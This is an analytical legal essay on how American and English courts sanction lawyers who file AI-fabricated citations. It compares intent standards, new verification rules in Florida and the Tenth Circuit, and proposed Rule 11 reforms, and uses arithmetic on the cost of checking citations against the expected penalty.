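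A less severe sanction is a wasted costs order, which makes a lawyer pay costs that another party incurred because the lawyer acted "improperly, unreasonably or negligently". The court can also refer the lawyer to a professional regulator. Barristers, who draft arguments and present them in court, must not knowingly or recklessly mislead a judge, and must also provide competent work. Solicitors, who run the case and hire the barrister, have similar duties and remain accountable for work they delegate. Sharp thought that a lawyer who files false citations will probably have breached at least one of these duties, and that a referral will usually be appropriate.

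In the first lawsuit, a homeless man named Ayinde wanted the London borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed his case. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, cited five nonexistent cases for him and said a statute required the council to provide housing, when the statute said only that the council "may". The council's solicitor told Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor who ran the law centre representing Ayinde, twice in writing that the cases could not be found. Forey drafted a reply that described the problem as "cosmetic errors". Amadigwe approved it with small changes to the pronouns, and a paralegal sent it. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, but did not decide whether Forey had used AI.

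Forey continued to deny using AI to prepare the document, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. Her lawyers could not find the five cases anywhere online except in reports of her own case. In Sharp's view, either Forey had deliberately included fake cases or she had used AI and lied about it in a signed witness statement. Both would be contempt, so the evidence was strong enough to begin contempt proceedings. The court chose not to because Forey was very junior, her supervisors might have failed her, the facts would be hard to settle in a summary hearing, and her regulator was already going to investigate.

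Both explanations involved more than carelessness. If Forey had admitted in February that she had used AI and not checked the results, the second would not have applied, and a judge might well have believed her about the first.

That is roughly what happened to Abid Hussain, the solicitor in the second lawsuit, an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. His client had researched the law, partly with AI tools, and Hussain copied the research into his own witness statement without verifying it. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that did not exist. One fake decision was attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. Sharp took this as a sign of innocence, since a deliberate fraud of that kind was bound to fail. She found no basis for contempt, but called Hussain's failure to check "lamentable" and referred him to the solicitors' regulator.

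Hussain had less excuse than David Schwartz in *Cohen*, because he knew the research came from his client. Both men convinced a judge that they had been sincere. That spared Schwartz sanctions in New York, but in London it only ruled out contempt, and the regulator could still examine whether Hussain had done his job.

Sharp also judged the people who worked on Ayinde's case separately. The paralegal was blameless because she had repeatedly asked Forey for the cases, passed everything to her supervisor and followed his instructions. The court did not suspect Amadigwe of any deception, but referred him to his regulator because the council's letters had been clear and his response inadequate.

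### Where intent matters

| Power | Fault the court required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 38, Sixth Circuit | Frivolous arguments; no intent | Irion and Egli pay fees and double costs |
| Rule 38, Tenth Circuit | Reckless disregard of duty, judged objectively | Amarsingh pays $1,000 and faces a referral |
| Rule 46(c), Fifth Circuit | Unbecoming conduct, including failure to check | Hersh pays $2,500, also under inherent power |
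| Competence rule, Third Circuit | Lack of thoroughness | Pallen receives a reprimand |
| Rule on the administration of justice, Fourth Circuit | Missing what a reasonable attorney would have found | Nwaubani receives an admonishment |
| Wasted costs, England | Improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct | Forey and the law centre pay £2,000 each |
| Candor rule, Third Circuit | Knowledge | No violation by Pallen |
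| Inherent power, Sixth Circuit | Bad faith or its equivalent | Irion and Egli pay $15,000 each |
| Contempt, England | Knowledge, or no honest belief | Enough evidence against Forey, but no proceedings |

Under the first six powers in the table, a sincere lawyer can be at fault, and what she knew or intended helps determine the penalty. The last three require something worse than carelessness. The Seventh Circuit's decision fits the first pattern. The court criticised Dec's lawyer for not checking and cited her lack of intent as a reason to stop at a warning.

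The English court needs proof of a guilty mind to send a lawyer to prison, but not to make him pay for the time he wasted. This is a more sensible use of intent than the rule in *Pennie & Edmonds*. In New York, whether a judge needs proof of bad faith depends on who raised the problem, even if the proposed penalty is as mild as circulating a memorandum.

The American appeals courts are less orderly than the table suggests. Bush relied on the court's inherent power, so he had to find bad faith before he could fine Irion and Egli, while Elrod could fine Hersh under Rule 46(c) without finding it. Whether a lawyer who was careless but did not act in bad faith can be fined therefore depends partly on which power the judges choose.

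### Whether a reward for candor makes lawyers check

Judges in all seven courts considered how the lawyer had behaved after the errors came to light, but honesty did not reliably lead to a lighter penalty. Amarsingh admitted using ChatGPT without verifying the results, and she still had to pay $1,000 and face a referral to Maryland's disciplinary authority. Nwaubani paid nothing, although his judges found his explanations tenuous. In *United States v. Farris*, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*, a court-appointed lawyer admitted filing AI-drafted briefs without properly verifying the citations. The Sixth Circuit removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal.

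Some of the credit was also for contrition more than candor. Dec's lawyer apologised fully but could not say where the fake cases came from. Sharp listed a more demanding factor, whether the lawyer had given "an immediate, full and truthful explanation". Such an explanation is better to reward than an apology, which anyone can make, because a judge can test the explanation against the evidence.

Even a well-designed reward for candor comes after the careless act, and it may encourage carelessness by lowering the fine a lawyer expects. Suppose a court fines evasive lawyers $5,000 and candid ones $1,000. A lawyer deciding whether to check her citations, who expects to confess if caught, risks only $1,000. Raising the fine for evasion to $15,000 would not change her decision. Fining everyone $5,000 would give her more reason to check but less reason to confess, and confessions save judges work.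 The judges in *Fletcher* had to search legal websites for summaries that Hersh never produced, and those in *Whiting* had to verify every citation themselves.

Chung offered a way to limit this problem by making the reward depend on timing. If Pallen had taken reasonable care before filing, there would have been no case against him. If he had checked when the government listed the errors and then told the court, the decision "would be different". Because he waited for a court order, his sincere remorse counted for less. This approach gives a lawyer who receives a warning a strong reason to check immediately. It gives lawyers less reason to check before filing, unless the court still records a breach against those who confess early.

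The questions judges now ask may do more to encourage that first check. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits both demanded to know how the lawyers had verified their briefs. A lawyer who expects that question has a reason to open each case she cites and keep a record of doing so. Hersh could not describe a single verification step, and the court concluded that there had been none.

The Texas judge who sanctioned her in June 2025 imposed no fine because he trusted that she had learned the importance of diligence and candor. She swore that her firm had taken steps to reinforce both. About three months later, she filed the reply brief with the 16 fabricated quotations. Her history is also a warning about leniency, but one relapse can't show that mild sanctions fail, because lawyers who heed a first warning don't appear in opinions like *Fletcher*.

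## New rules that make the filer vouch for every citation

In *Fletcher* and *Whiting*, appeals judges had to question the lawyers afterwards to learn how they had checked their briefs. During 2026, several American courts began making filers vouch for their citations in advance. The new rules are similar, but small differences in wording decide what happens to a careful lawyer who still misses a fake case. The lawyer has broken their promise if they vouched that every case is real, but not if they promised only to check.

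### Florida's unqualified promise

The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, an opinion of 28 May 2026, added a line to what people tell the state's courts by signing a document. Each signer now represents four things:

1. The signer has read the document.
2. There are good grounds for it, "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief".
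3. Its purpose is not delay.
4. The legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited".

The fourth item is new and took effect on 15 June. It applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves, whether or not they used AI. David Schwartz in *Cohen* and William Cranford in *Johnson* didn't know that a chatbot had produced the citations they signed for, so neither would have known that a rule limited to AI-assisted filings applied to him.

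The words about knowledge and belief appear only in the second item, so the fourth, read literally, is a guarantee. If a cited case doesn't exist, the signer has made a false representation, however carefully he checked. Judges often assume that drafters who put a qualifier in one item and left it out of another did so on purpose.

Another possible explanation is that the justices left the qualifier out of the fourth item only to deny lawyers a good-faith excuse. The second item closely follows the 1938 version of Rule 11, which federal judges came to treat as a test of good faith. Like that version, it doesn't mention an inquiry. If the fourth item had the second item's qualifier, a lawyer who sincerely believed a fake case was real could have said that he vouched for it to the best of his belief.

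Their opinion doesn't discuss a lawyer who checks carefully and is still wrong. But judges "may" impose sanctions, so a judge could find that such a lawyer broke the rule and impose none. Sanctions range from a reprimand to contempt and dismissal of the case, and there is no safe harbor. A judge can act alone or on a party's motion, and the text doesn't set different state-of-mind requirements for the two.

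A guarantee and a duty of care lead to nearly the same result when a case is wholly invented, because any lookup would expose it. They differ more over whether a case is "accurately cited", because even careful people mistype page numbers. Karen Iovino's lawyers said they had given a real decision the wrong court and year.

It is also unclear whether citing a case accurately means more than getting its name, volume and page right. If it doesn't, a lawyer could do what Heather Hersh did in *Fletcher*, where she attached 15 false quotations to real decisions, and still sign Florida's statement truthfully.

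### The same words under Rule 11

The day after the Florida opinion, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, proposed to the federal rules committee that filers certify that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited", which is Florida's wording with one word missing. Her email refers to Rule 11(a), but she reproduced the list in Rule 11(b) and added the new item at the end. Filers certify everything in that list only to the best of their belief after a reasonable inquiry.

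In that position, Florida's words create a duty of care. Suppose a lawyer has a trained assistant look up all 40 cases in a brief and opens the ten most important herself. The assistant ticks the wrong line, and a fake case stays in the brief. Read literally, Florida's rule makes the lawyer's representation false. Under Barksdale's version, a judge would decide whether her way of checking was reasonable. Many judges would probably accept it, although Kearney, who faulted Yen-Yi Anderson for not checking the citations herself, might not.

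The addition would close the gap that *Cohen* exposed, because a correct statement of law could no longer excuse the fake cases cited for it. But it might open a smaller gap, because the provision that protects clients with lawyers from fines for bad legal arguments refers only to Rule 11(b)(2). Unless the drafters extended that protection, a judge could fine a client who was responsible for a breach of the new item, for example by supplying the fake cases. The addition also would not settle whether a judge must find bad faith to impose sanctions without a motion. A New York judge who reads *Pennie* broadly would still have to.

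Barksdale said she wanted to keep judges who see a gap in Rule 11 from issuing more standing orders, which are instructions that apply to all the cases before an individual judge. These orders also mix the standard about checking with the standard about the result. The District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* has filers certify that a human reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy and that all citations refer to "actual non-fictitious cases or cited authority".

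### The Tenth Circuit's certificate

On 20 November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule on AI-assisted filings. From 1 January 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that a human has verified all the authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*).

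РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian legal news agency's report drawing on Reuters and the court's documents, gives more detail. Filers may still use AI, but they must make sure that every authority exists, that quotations and references are accurate, and that the decisions support their arguments. The record must support their factual claims, and the filing must have no improper purpose. These requirements clearly cover false quotations and misused real cases, which Florida's wording may not cover.

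A lawyer can sincerely believe a case is real without looking it up. But if he signs a certificate that somebody looked it up, knowing that nobody did, he is making a false statement, and a judge could punish that even under the bad-faith test. David Schwartz could hardly have signed such a certificate without first asking E. Danya Perry whether she had verified the cases.

The table compares the three wordings. Its results are inferred from the text of the first two and from press accounts of the third.

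| Wording | What the filer vouches for | Careful check that misses a fake | No check, but every case is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, read literally | The authorities exist and the citations are accurate | Breach | No breach of this item |
| Barksdale's proposal | The same, to the best of a belief formed after reasonable inquiry | No breach | Arguably a breach, because no inquiry came first |
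| Tenth Circuit | A human verified the authorities and quotations | Probably no breach | Breach, because the certificate is false |

The last column shows an advantage of the Tenth Circuit's approach. A lawyer who skips the check breaks the rule even if the citations turn out to be correct, although the court will seldom find out. The approach's weakness is that people sign standard wording without thinking. Peter LoDuca signed the *Mata* brief under penalty of perjury after reading it only for flow and grammar. If firms paste the same certificate at the end of every brief, lawyers may soon stop noticing it.

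The court can act on its own initiative or on a motion, and can sanction the lawyer who signed, the client, or both. It can impose fines, make them pay the other side's costs and legal fees, or begin disciplinary proceedings against the lawyer. It can also strike the document, dismiss the appeal, uphold the decision below, or treat the affected issue as waived, so the party loses the right to argue it.

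Waiver may hurt the client more than the lawyer. In *Whiting*, Bush accepted that real authority might have supported a reversal, and he did not sanction Glenn Whiting for his lawyers' citations. If a court treats an issue as waived, an equally blameless client can lose a good argument. Waiver is easier to justify against someone who represents herself, because she chose the citations.

The Tenth Circuit already had most of these powers. In February 2026 it fined Kusmin Amarsingh under Rule 38. In its *Order and Judgment* on Rashonna Moore's employment discrimination appeal, it rejected the appeal on other grounds and, in the alternative, dismissed it as a sanction for misusing generative AI. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the draft rule, the court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, explained the rule by saying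 that lawyers already had to check their filings, but the court kept seeing AI-assisted ones that did not meet this requirement. The court invited comments until 18 October and, according to РАПСИ, received only a few.

State courts are also adopting or considering verification rules. Connecticut's judges now require filers to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, and threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pennsylvania may require lawyers, other court filers to verify AI-generated citations* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania may adopt a verification rule too.

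### Why the Fifth Circuit dropped its version

The Fifth Circuit had considered requiring a certificate much earlier. Its draft rule, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*, required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft the document or that someone had reviewed all the generated text, including the citations and legal analysis. If a filer materially misrepresented the use of AI, the court could strike the document and impose sanctions, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Eyes Barring AI Use, Mandating Accuracy Check*.

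The Fifth Circuit's draft required filers to vouch for their citations only if someone had used AI, and filers don't always know which tools produced their material. Sarah Forey, the trainee barrister in *Ayinde*, said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. Under the draft, Cranford would have certified, sincerely but wrongly, that nobody had used AI, and would not have had to certify anything about the citations. The Tenth Circuit's rule may have the same weakness, since Henderson and РАПСИ both describe it as applying to filings prepared with AI.

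Lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough, and the Fifth Circuit dropped the plan in 2024. Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence* reports that several law scholars agreed and hoped other courts would follow. In February 2026, the court's *Whats New in the Clerks Office* noted that it was still finding false or inaccurate AI-generated citations. This doesn't prove that the certificate would have worked, because the court never tried it.

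### Whether the existing duties are enough

Some judges think Rule 11 already requires everything in the new rules. Magistrate Judge Jason Robertson (2026), in *Candor, Accuracy, and Responsibility in Court Filings*, tells filers in his Oklahoma court that they already certify that their authorities "exist and are accurately represented". In his view, a reasonable inquiry requires a human to verify them. He doesn't make filers disclose their use of AI, and disclosing it will not reduce a sanction.

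If Robertson is right, Barksdale's addition would change nothing. But Rule 11 doesn't contain the words he uses about authorities, and her proposal would add very similar ones. He also moves between the two standards, describing the duty as one of reasonable inquiry and then calling responsibility for accuracy "absolute".

In June 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema said that federal judges in Alexandria, Virginia, did not plan to issue standing orders on AI, but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Extra rules also have drawbacks. Bloomberg Law's *AI use in law practice needs common sense not more court rules* describes law firms resisting clients who want them to use AI to save money, partly because of negative messages from judges. It also quotes a commentator, Ambrogi, who thought new rules were unnecessary and worried about a "Babel-like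 approach" in which each court wrote its own.

The problem may be shrinking without new rules. Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, who tracks court cases involving invented citations around the world, found that their number fell in 2026. Charlotin credits greater awareness and better AI models. The decline makes a new rule less urgent, but if better models explain most of it, lawyers may not be checking any more than before. The false quotations that Elrod described in *Fletcher* are also harder to notice than invented cases, so counts may miss some of the remaining errors.

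A new rule can give fair warning even if it only repeats an existing duty. In *McCarthy*, Daniel Pallen avoided a fine partly because the Third Circuit had not addressed AI before. A lawyer in the Tenth Circuit will not be able to make a similar argument after 1 January.

Gunder argued in 2024 that the existing rule was inadequate and that this was probably driving judges to issue standing orders. Later cases support some of her argument. For example, she pointed out that Rule 11 doesn't cover discovery motions, which is why Manasco could not use it in *Johnson* a year later.

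Gunder also concluded that courts would generally be unable to use Rule 11 against lawyers who relied on AI negligently. The outcomes in *Cohen* and *Iovino* fit that prediction. But judges in Louisiana, Kansas and Pennsylvania have fined lawyers under Rule 11 without finding bad faith, and Rodriguez found many federal judges who had sanctioned lawyers for unintentionally relying on fictitious authorities. The safe harbor has mattered less than Gunder feared, because judges have started most of the proceedings themselves.

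Penalties have varied more than the early cases suggested. The individual fines Rodriguez compiled ranged from $250 to $7,500. UIC Law Library describes a case in which a lawyer and their firm had to pay more than $47,000 of the defendants' legal fees. It also describes *Heimkes*, an Alabama case in which the judge found bad faith and relied on inherent power and the state's professional rules as well as Rule 11. This practice of adding other sources of authority somewhat supports Gunder's view that Rule 11 is not enough by itself.

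Her practical advice is still good. She urged courts to avoid bans and mandatory disclosure, and to adopt rules through a formal process instead of leaving each judge to write an order. The Florida Supreme Court adopted its amendment mainly to replace the varied AI orders of the state's circuit courts, some of which had required disclosure.

The duty to check a citation is clear enough without a new rule, but it is much less clear whether a judge can enforce it against a sincere lawyer. Brinkema's court is in the Fourth Circuit, where the "akin to contempt" test leaves that uncertain, so her warning may be harder to carry out than it sounds. A certificate like the Tenth Circuit's would help a little by giving judges better evidence of bad faith, though changing the standard would be more direct.

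### What Rodriguez would change

Rodriguez proposes to do that. He argues that the penalties so far have not deterred careless lawyers, partly because AI is now so common in legal work and lawyers save money by not checking. In a 2025 survey that he cites, 54% of lawyers at private American firms said they used generative AI at work. He would make four changes to Rule 11:

- clarify what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves
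- reject the bad-faith test in proceedings that a judge starts
- remove the safe harbor for invented law
- give judges more freedom to compensate the people harmed

The second change is the most valuable. The bad-faith test comes from a committee note and a court's reading of it, so one sentence in the rule could end the dispute. Judges wouldn't have to be harsh, because sanctions would still be discretionary. Judge Furman could have found that David Schwartz broke the rule and only warned him.

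Removing the safe harbor is harder to assess. It seems wrong that a lawyer who skipped a check that would have taken minutes can escape sanctions by withdrawing the brief. But the 1983 rule, which had no safe harbor, gave lawyers little reason to abandon a bad position, and Rodriguez's change would bring back part of that problem. Judges could reduce it by penalizing lawyers much less if they correct the brief at once.

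The exception would also need to be narrow. If it covered misused precedents as well as invented cases and quotations, parties could file sanctions motions without warning over ordinary disagreements about the law.

Wider compensation would help opponents who spend hours searching for cases that don't exist. Judges who act without a motion can't award them legal fees under Rule 11, and have disagreed about whether § 1927 lets them do so. But fee awards encouraged the flood of motions in the 1980s, and Rodriguez's proposals would again let parties seek them without first giving the other side time to withdraw the filing. Capping awards at what the opponent spent to find and expose the fakes would reduce the risk of another flood, because a doubtful motion would bring little profit.

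### Rule 11 in committee

Only the federal rulemaking process or Congress can change Rule 11 for the whole country. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), dated 6 May, proposed six amendments, none of them to Rule 11. Barksdale sent her suggestion about three weeks later. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Advisory Committee on Civil Rules meeting* lists the committee's next meeting as 21 October in Washington. By November, U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, listed the agenda book for October but no minutes, so there was no official account of what the members had decided.

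A quick amendment looks unlikely. In 2025 a separate committee on evidence rules approved a draft rule that would have tested AI-generated evidence for reliability as judges test expert testimony, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. In May 2026 the committee declined to take rules on such evidence further, Baker Botts reports. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* attributes the wider difficulty of making rules about AI to the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and disagreement about how to define AI.

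Barksdale's addition doesn't mention AI, so it avoids the problem of defining it, but rulemaking would still be slow. The six amendments in the May report went out for public comment in August 2025. If the committee published a change to Rule 11 in August 2027, it would normally take effect in December 2029. Florida's amendment took effect 18 days after the court announced it, and the public had until August to comment.

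## Which standard makes people check: incentives and evidence

Rodriguez wants one objective test for the whole country, mainly so that lawyers will check what AI gives them. Court opinions are poor evidence of whether it would have that effect, because judges rarely write about briefs whose cited cases are all real. Simple arithmetic shows why the standard could matter, but the evidence that it does is much weaker.

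### What a check is worth

Suppose a lawyer cares only about money and can remove every fake from a brief by checking it. Checking then pays if it costs less than this:

chance of an error × chance of discovery × chance that a judge finds fault × loss

The legal standard mainly affects how likely a judge is to find fault. If a lawyer files a fake citation without checking it, a judge is almost certain to find fault under the objective test and less likely to under the bad-faith test.

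Suppose a lawyer's brief cites 20 cases that came from an AI tool, and 2% of the tool's citations are fake. Looking up each case takes five minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, so checking them all costs $500. If the errors are independent, the chance that the brief contains at least one fake is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Suppose also that the opponent or the judge notices a fake 80% of the time, and that a lawyer found at fault loses $5,000.

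Under the objective test, where failing to check is enough for fault, the expected penalty is 0.33 × 0.8 × $5,000, or about $1,330, so the lawyer should do the $500 check. Under the bad-faith test, if judges find bad faith in only one case in ten, the expected penalty falls to $133, and skipping the check saves the lawyer $367 on average. A worse tool would not change that decision, because the expected penalty would be only $400 even if every brief contained a fake. At the 2% error rate, the penalty would have to be about $18,800 to make checking worthwhile under the bad-faith test, compared with $1,880 under the objective test.

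The comparison depends heavily on the figure of one in ten, which is a guess. If judges found bad faith more than about 38% of the time, the check would be worth doing under either test.

Now suppose the tool improves and invents only one citation in a thousand. The chance of a fake in the brief falls to 2%, and the expected penalty falls to $79 under the objective test and $8 under the bad-faith test. A $500 check no longer saves money under either test. The objective test therefore makes the most difference while tools still make mistakes fairly often.

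Real lawyers also check because they are conscientious or want to win, and some can bill the client for the time. They also act on the error rate they expect, which may differ from the actual one. Steven Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, so he presumably thought it would almost never invent a case, and no fine could have deterred him from a risk he didn't see. But the objective test at least gives lawyers a reason to learn how often their tools fail, because ignorance is a poor excuse under that test, though a good one under the bad-faith test.

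Rodriguez draws on deterrence theory, which holds that a punishment works through its certainty, severity and swiftness. In the formula, certainty is the chance of being discovered multiplied by the chance of being found at fault. A judge can make up for low certainty with severe penalties, but then a few lawyers pay enormous sums while most who did the same thing pay nothing. The formula leaves out swiftness, which also favours the objective test because a judge can rule faster by asking how a lawyer checked the brief than by working out what the lawyer privately believed.

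The chance of discovery can matter as much as the legal standard. An opponent in court has a reason to look for mistakes, but scientific papers have no opponent. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 did not exist. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. If courts noticed only 5% of faulty briefs, the expected penalty in the example would be $83 under the objective test, less than under the bad-faith test with 80% discovery.

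### What lawyers have lost

Rodriguez lists 41 cases, decided between June 2023 and November 2025, in which judges sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 for false citations and similar errors. Judges imposed fines in 31 of them, counting one fine that a magistrate judge had only recommended. The median fine was $2,000 per case, even counting fines shared by several lawyers. If the loss is $2,000 instead of $5,000, the expected penalty under the objective test is about $530, barely more than the cost of checking.

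The average is higher because of legal fees. Courts awarded them in eight of the 41 cases, for a total of about $155,500, nearly twice the total of all 31 fines. More than half of that came from *ByoPlanet v. Johansson*, in which a Florida lawyer had to pay $85,567.75 for false citations across four related cases. Fines and fees together average about $5,800 per case, so the $5,000 in the example is realistic as an average but more than most of these lawyers paid.

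The fine is often not the worst penalty. The judge in *ByoPlanet* also made the lawyer attach the sanctions order to every complaint he filed in that court for two years. In a Massachusetts insurance case, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. A lawyer who expects to lose clients over a bad filing has reason to check even if the likely fine is small.

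### How much checking stays reasonable

The arithmetic so far concerns the lawyer's own interests. Negligence law has a similar formula for what is reasonable towards other people: a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose and sank in New York harbour. The harm in this formula is what other people suffer, whether or not a judge fines the lawyer.

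False citations can be expensive for other people. Rodriguez describes a case about a Puerto Rican soccer league in which one side's filings contained at least 55 defective citations, and the judge approved payment for about 253 hours of the other side's legal work. A fake that nobody notices can do more damage. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a divorce case, a Georgia trial court signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer that relied on nonexistent cases. The special master in *Lacey* admitted that the fake authorities had persuaded, or at least intrigued, him until he tried to look them up.

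Suppose a brief with a fake citation costs other people $10,000 on average. If an AI tool invents 2% of its citations, the expected harm from a brief with 20 citations is about $3,300, so a full check costing $500 is clearly due. At 0.1%, the expected harm is $198, and by Hand's formula a lawyer could reasonably skip the full check, but a cheaper one might still be due. Confirming only that each case exists could take one minute per citation instead of five, which would cost $100 for the whole brief. If a service could check all 20 citations for $25, the lawyer should use it unless the AI tool invented fewer than about one citation in 8,000.

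People who use better models therefore still have a duty to check, but different checks become worth making, and invented cases become a less useful measure of risk. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI errors. In 933 of them, somebody had cited a real authority for something it did not support. Finding this error requires reading the decision, which takes longer than confirming that it exists.

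Judges have not applied Hand's formula to citations in this way. Barbier and the Second Circuit expect lawyers to read the cases they cite, whichever tool found them. This fixed minimum makes sense as long as reading the cases takes fairly little effort. It also spares judges from estimating the error rate of a product that may have changed since the lawyer used it.

Checking also takes the least work overall when the filer does it. Judge Mills of Mississippi complained of a "creation-response imbalance", in which one side produces a fake brief with a click and the opponent and the court must then work through its citations. If the filer checks first, the others avoid most of that work.

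### When it pays not to know

A test based on what people knew can give them a reason not to check. *Mata* and *Cohen* showed that, under the bad-faith test, a lawyer who looks up a fake case and ignores the result can end up worse off than one who never looks. Checking is still the better choice for anyone willing to act on what he finds, but the test gives him little reason to check in the first place.

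The incentive not to ask is probably stronger for supervisors. A partner who asks which AI tools the associates used may learn something that would later count against her. If she doesn't ask, each lawyer may lack a different fact, as Cohen and David Schwartz did.

Under the bad-faith test, a cautious but unscrupulous lawyer might also avoid running an automatic citation checker, because a report that marks cases as doubtful is a written record that the lawyer had reason to suspect them. Under the objective test, failing to use a cheap and reliable checker would be evidence of carelessness.

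Under the doctrine of conscious avoidance, courts can treat some of these people as if they had known, but only if they strongly suspected a specific fact. If a tool invents 2% of its citations, each one is 98% likely to be real, so a lawyer who knows the exact rate and doesn't check has no strong suspicion about any one citation and is only reckless.

A finding of conscious avoidance depends largely on how the judge describes the fact the lawyer avoided. If a tool invents 6.57% of its citations, a brief with 20 of them has about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake. A lawyer who knew this would know that the brief probably cited a fake case, without suspecting any particular one. A judge could call that conscious avoidance of whether the brief was accurate. But at an error rate of 0.1%, the chance for the whole brief is only 2%, so the argument gets weaker as tools improve.

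Conscious avoidance works best after a specific warning, such as a brief in which the opponent lists cases it could not find. By then the lawyer has already filed the fake, so the doctrine gives people more reason to correct a filing than to check it beforehand. Castel's broader holding about signing after no inquiry would restore most of the incentive to check, but only by punishing the same omission that the objective test punishes.

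*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more innocent reason people stop checking. A lawyer who reads several accurate paragraphs gains confidence in the tool and may become less careful just before it invents something. The paper illustrates this with a mathematical model in which output switches from correct to false at a calculable point. The model uses only one component to represent an entire AI system, and its numbers were chosen for illustration, so it doesn't show that real tools fail at such predictable points. The paper's advice to check every citation, not only the first few, is still sound.

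### Hindsight and excessive caution

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A judge who knows that a case is fake may therefore decide that any check that missed it was inadequate. The objective test is more open to this mistake than a test of what the lawyer actually believed.

For invented cases, though, the mistake would have little effect on the incentive to check. If a careful check catches 98% of the fakes from the tool with a 2% error rate, the chance that one gets through somewhere in the brief is about 0.8%. Even if the judge always blamed the lawyer unfairly when that happened, her expected penalty would be about $32, compared with $1,330 without checking. A record of what she checked would help the judge avoid the mistake.

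Hindsight is a bigger problem in disputes over what a real case means, because careful reading does not protect a lawyer if the judge thinks her interpretation was plainly wrong.

Another objection is that fear of sanctions will make lawyers check too much or avoid useful tools. In the example, lawyers can waste at most $500 a brief on looking up cases. If AI saves five hours of research, worth $1,500, a lawyer who uses it and looks up every case is still $1,000 ahead. So an objective test that requires only a lookup should not drive many lawyers away from AI.

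Very large penalties could make lawyers check. At an error rate of 0.1%, the loss would have to exceed about $31,500 before a $500 check paid for itself under the objective test. If judges raised fines that far because lawyers had stopped checking, they would make lawyers spend $500 to prevent an expected harm of $198. As tools improve, making checks cheaper would be better than continuing to raise penalties.

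### People without lawyers

The objective test seems harshest on people who represent themselves. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that their share of court filings with AI errors has risen every year. They are also using AI more. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

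Many of these people do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, so the threat of a sanction cannot make them check. Most also lack a subscription to a commercial legal database, and the free ones have gaps. In a test by Liu and colleagues, 132 genuine citations returned no result in CourtListener, a large free collection of American court opinions. A person who looks up a real case there may wrongly conclude that it is fake, or may get used to missing results and ignore one when the case really is fake.

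The bad-faith test would excuse most people who file without a lawyer, but it would leave their opponents to find out which citations are fake. It would not save their lawsuits either, since a judge who disregards the fake cases may find nothing left to support the argument. Rule 11 already allows some leniency because it requires an inquiry that is reasonable "under the circumstances". A judge could expect a person without a lawyer to search a free database and tell the court about any case they could not find. A first failure might deserve only a warning that explains the problem in plain language.

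Better access to court decisions would do more to make people check than either standard. In Canada, lawyers' regulatory bodies maintain CanLII, a free collection with nearly complete coverage of court decisions since 2001. A tribunal in Ontario could therefore say that checking takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Liu and colleagues worry that if American courts keep raising sanctions without improving access, people who can't afford a lawyer may give up on AI, while firms with good databases keep using it.

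### Error rates and automatic checkers

To measure how often chatbots invent citations, Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the default for non-paying users. They checked the more than 8,000 citations it produced against CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name did not match its place in the law reports. Some of their results can be used directly in the example.

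| Tool | False citations | Chance of a fake among 20 | Expected penalty, objective test | Expected penalty, bad faith found one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-3.5 | About 25% | Over 99% | $3,990 | $399 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 74% | $2,970 | $297 |
| Invented example | 2% | 33% | $1,330 | $133 |
| Best GPT-4o version, 2024 | 1.23% | 22% | $880 | $88 |
| Invented example | 0.1% | 2% | $79 | $8 |

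When checking costs $500, every user of these real models has a reason to check under the objective test, but none does under the bad-faith test. The 20 citations are probably not independent in practice. Fake citations tend to cluster, so fewer briefs contain any, but the briefs that do are easier to spot.

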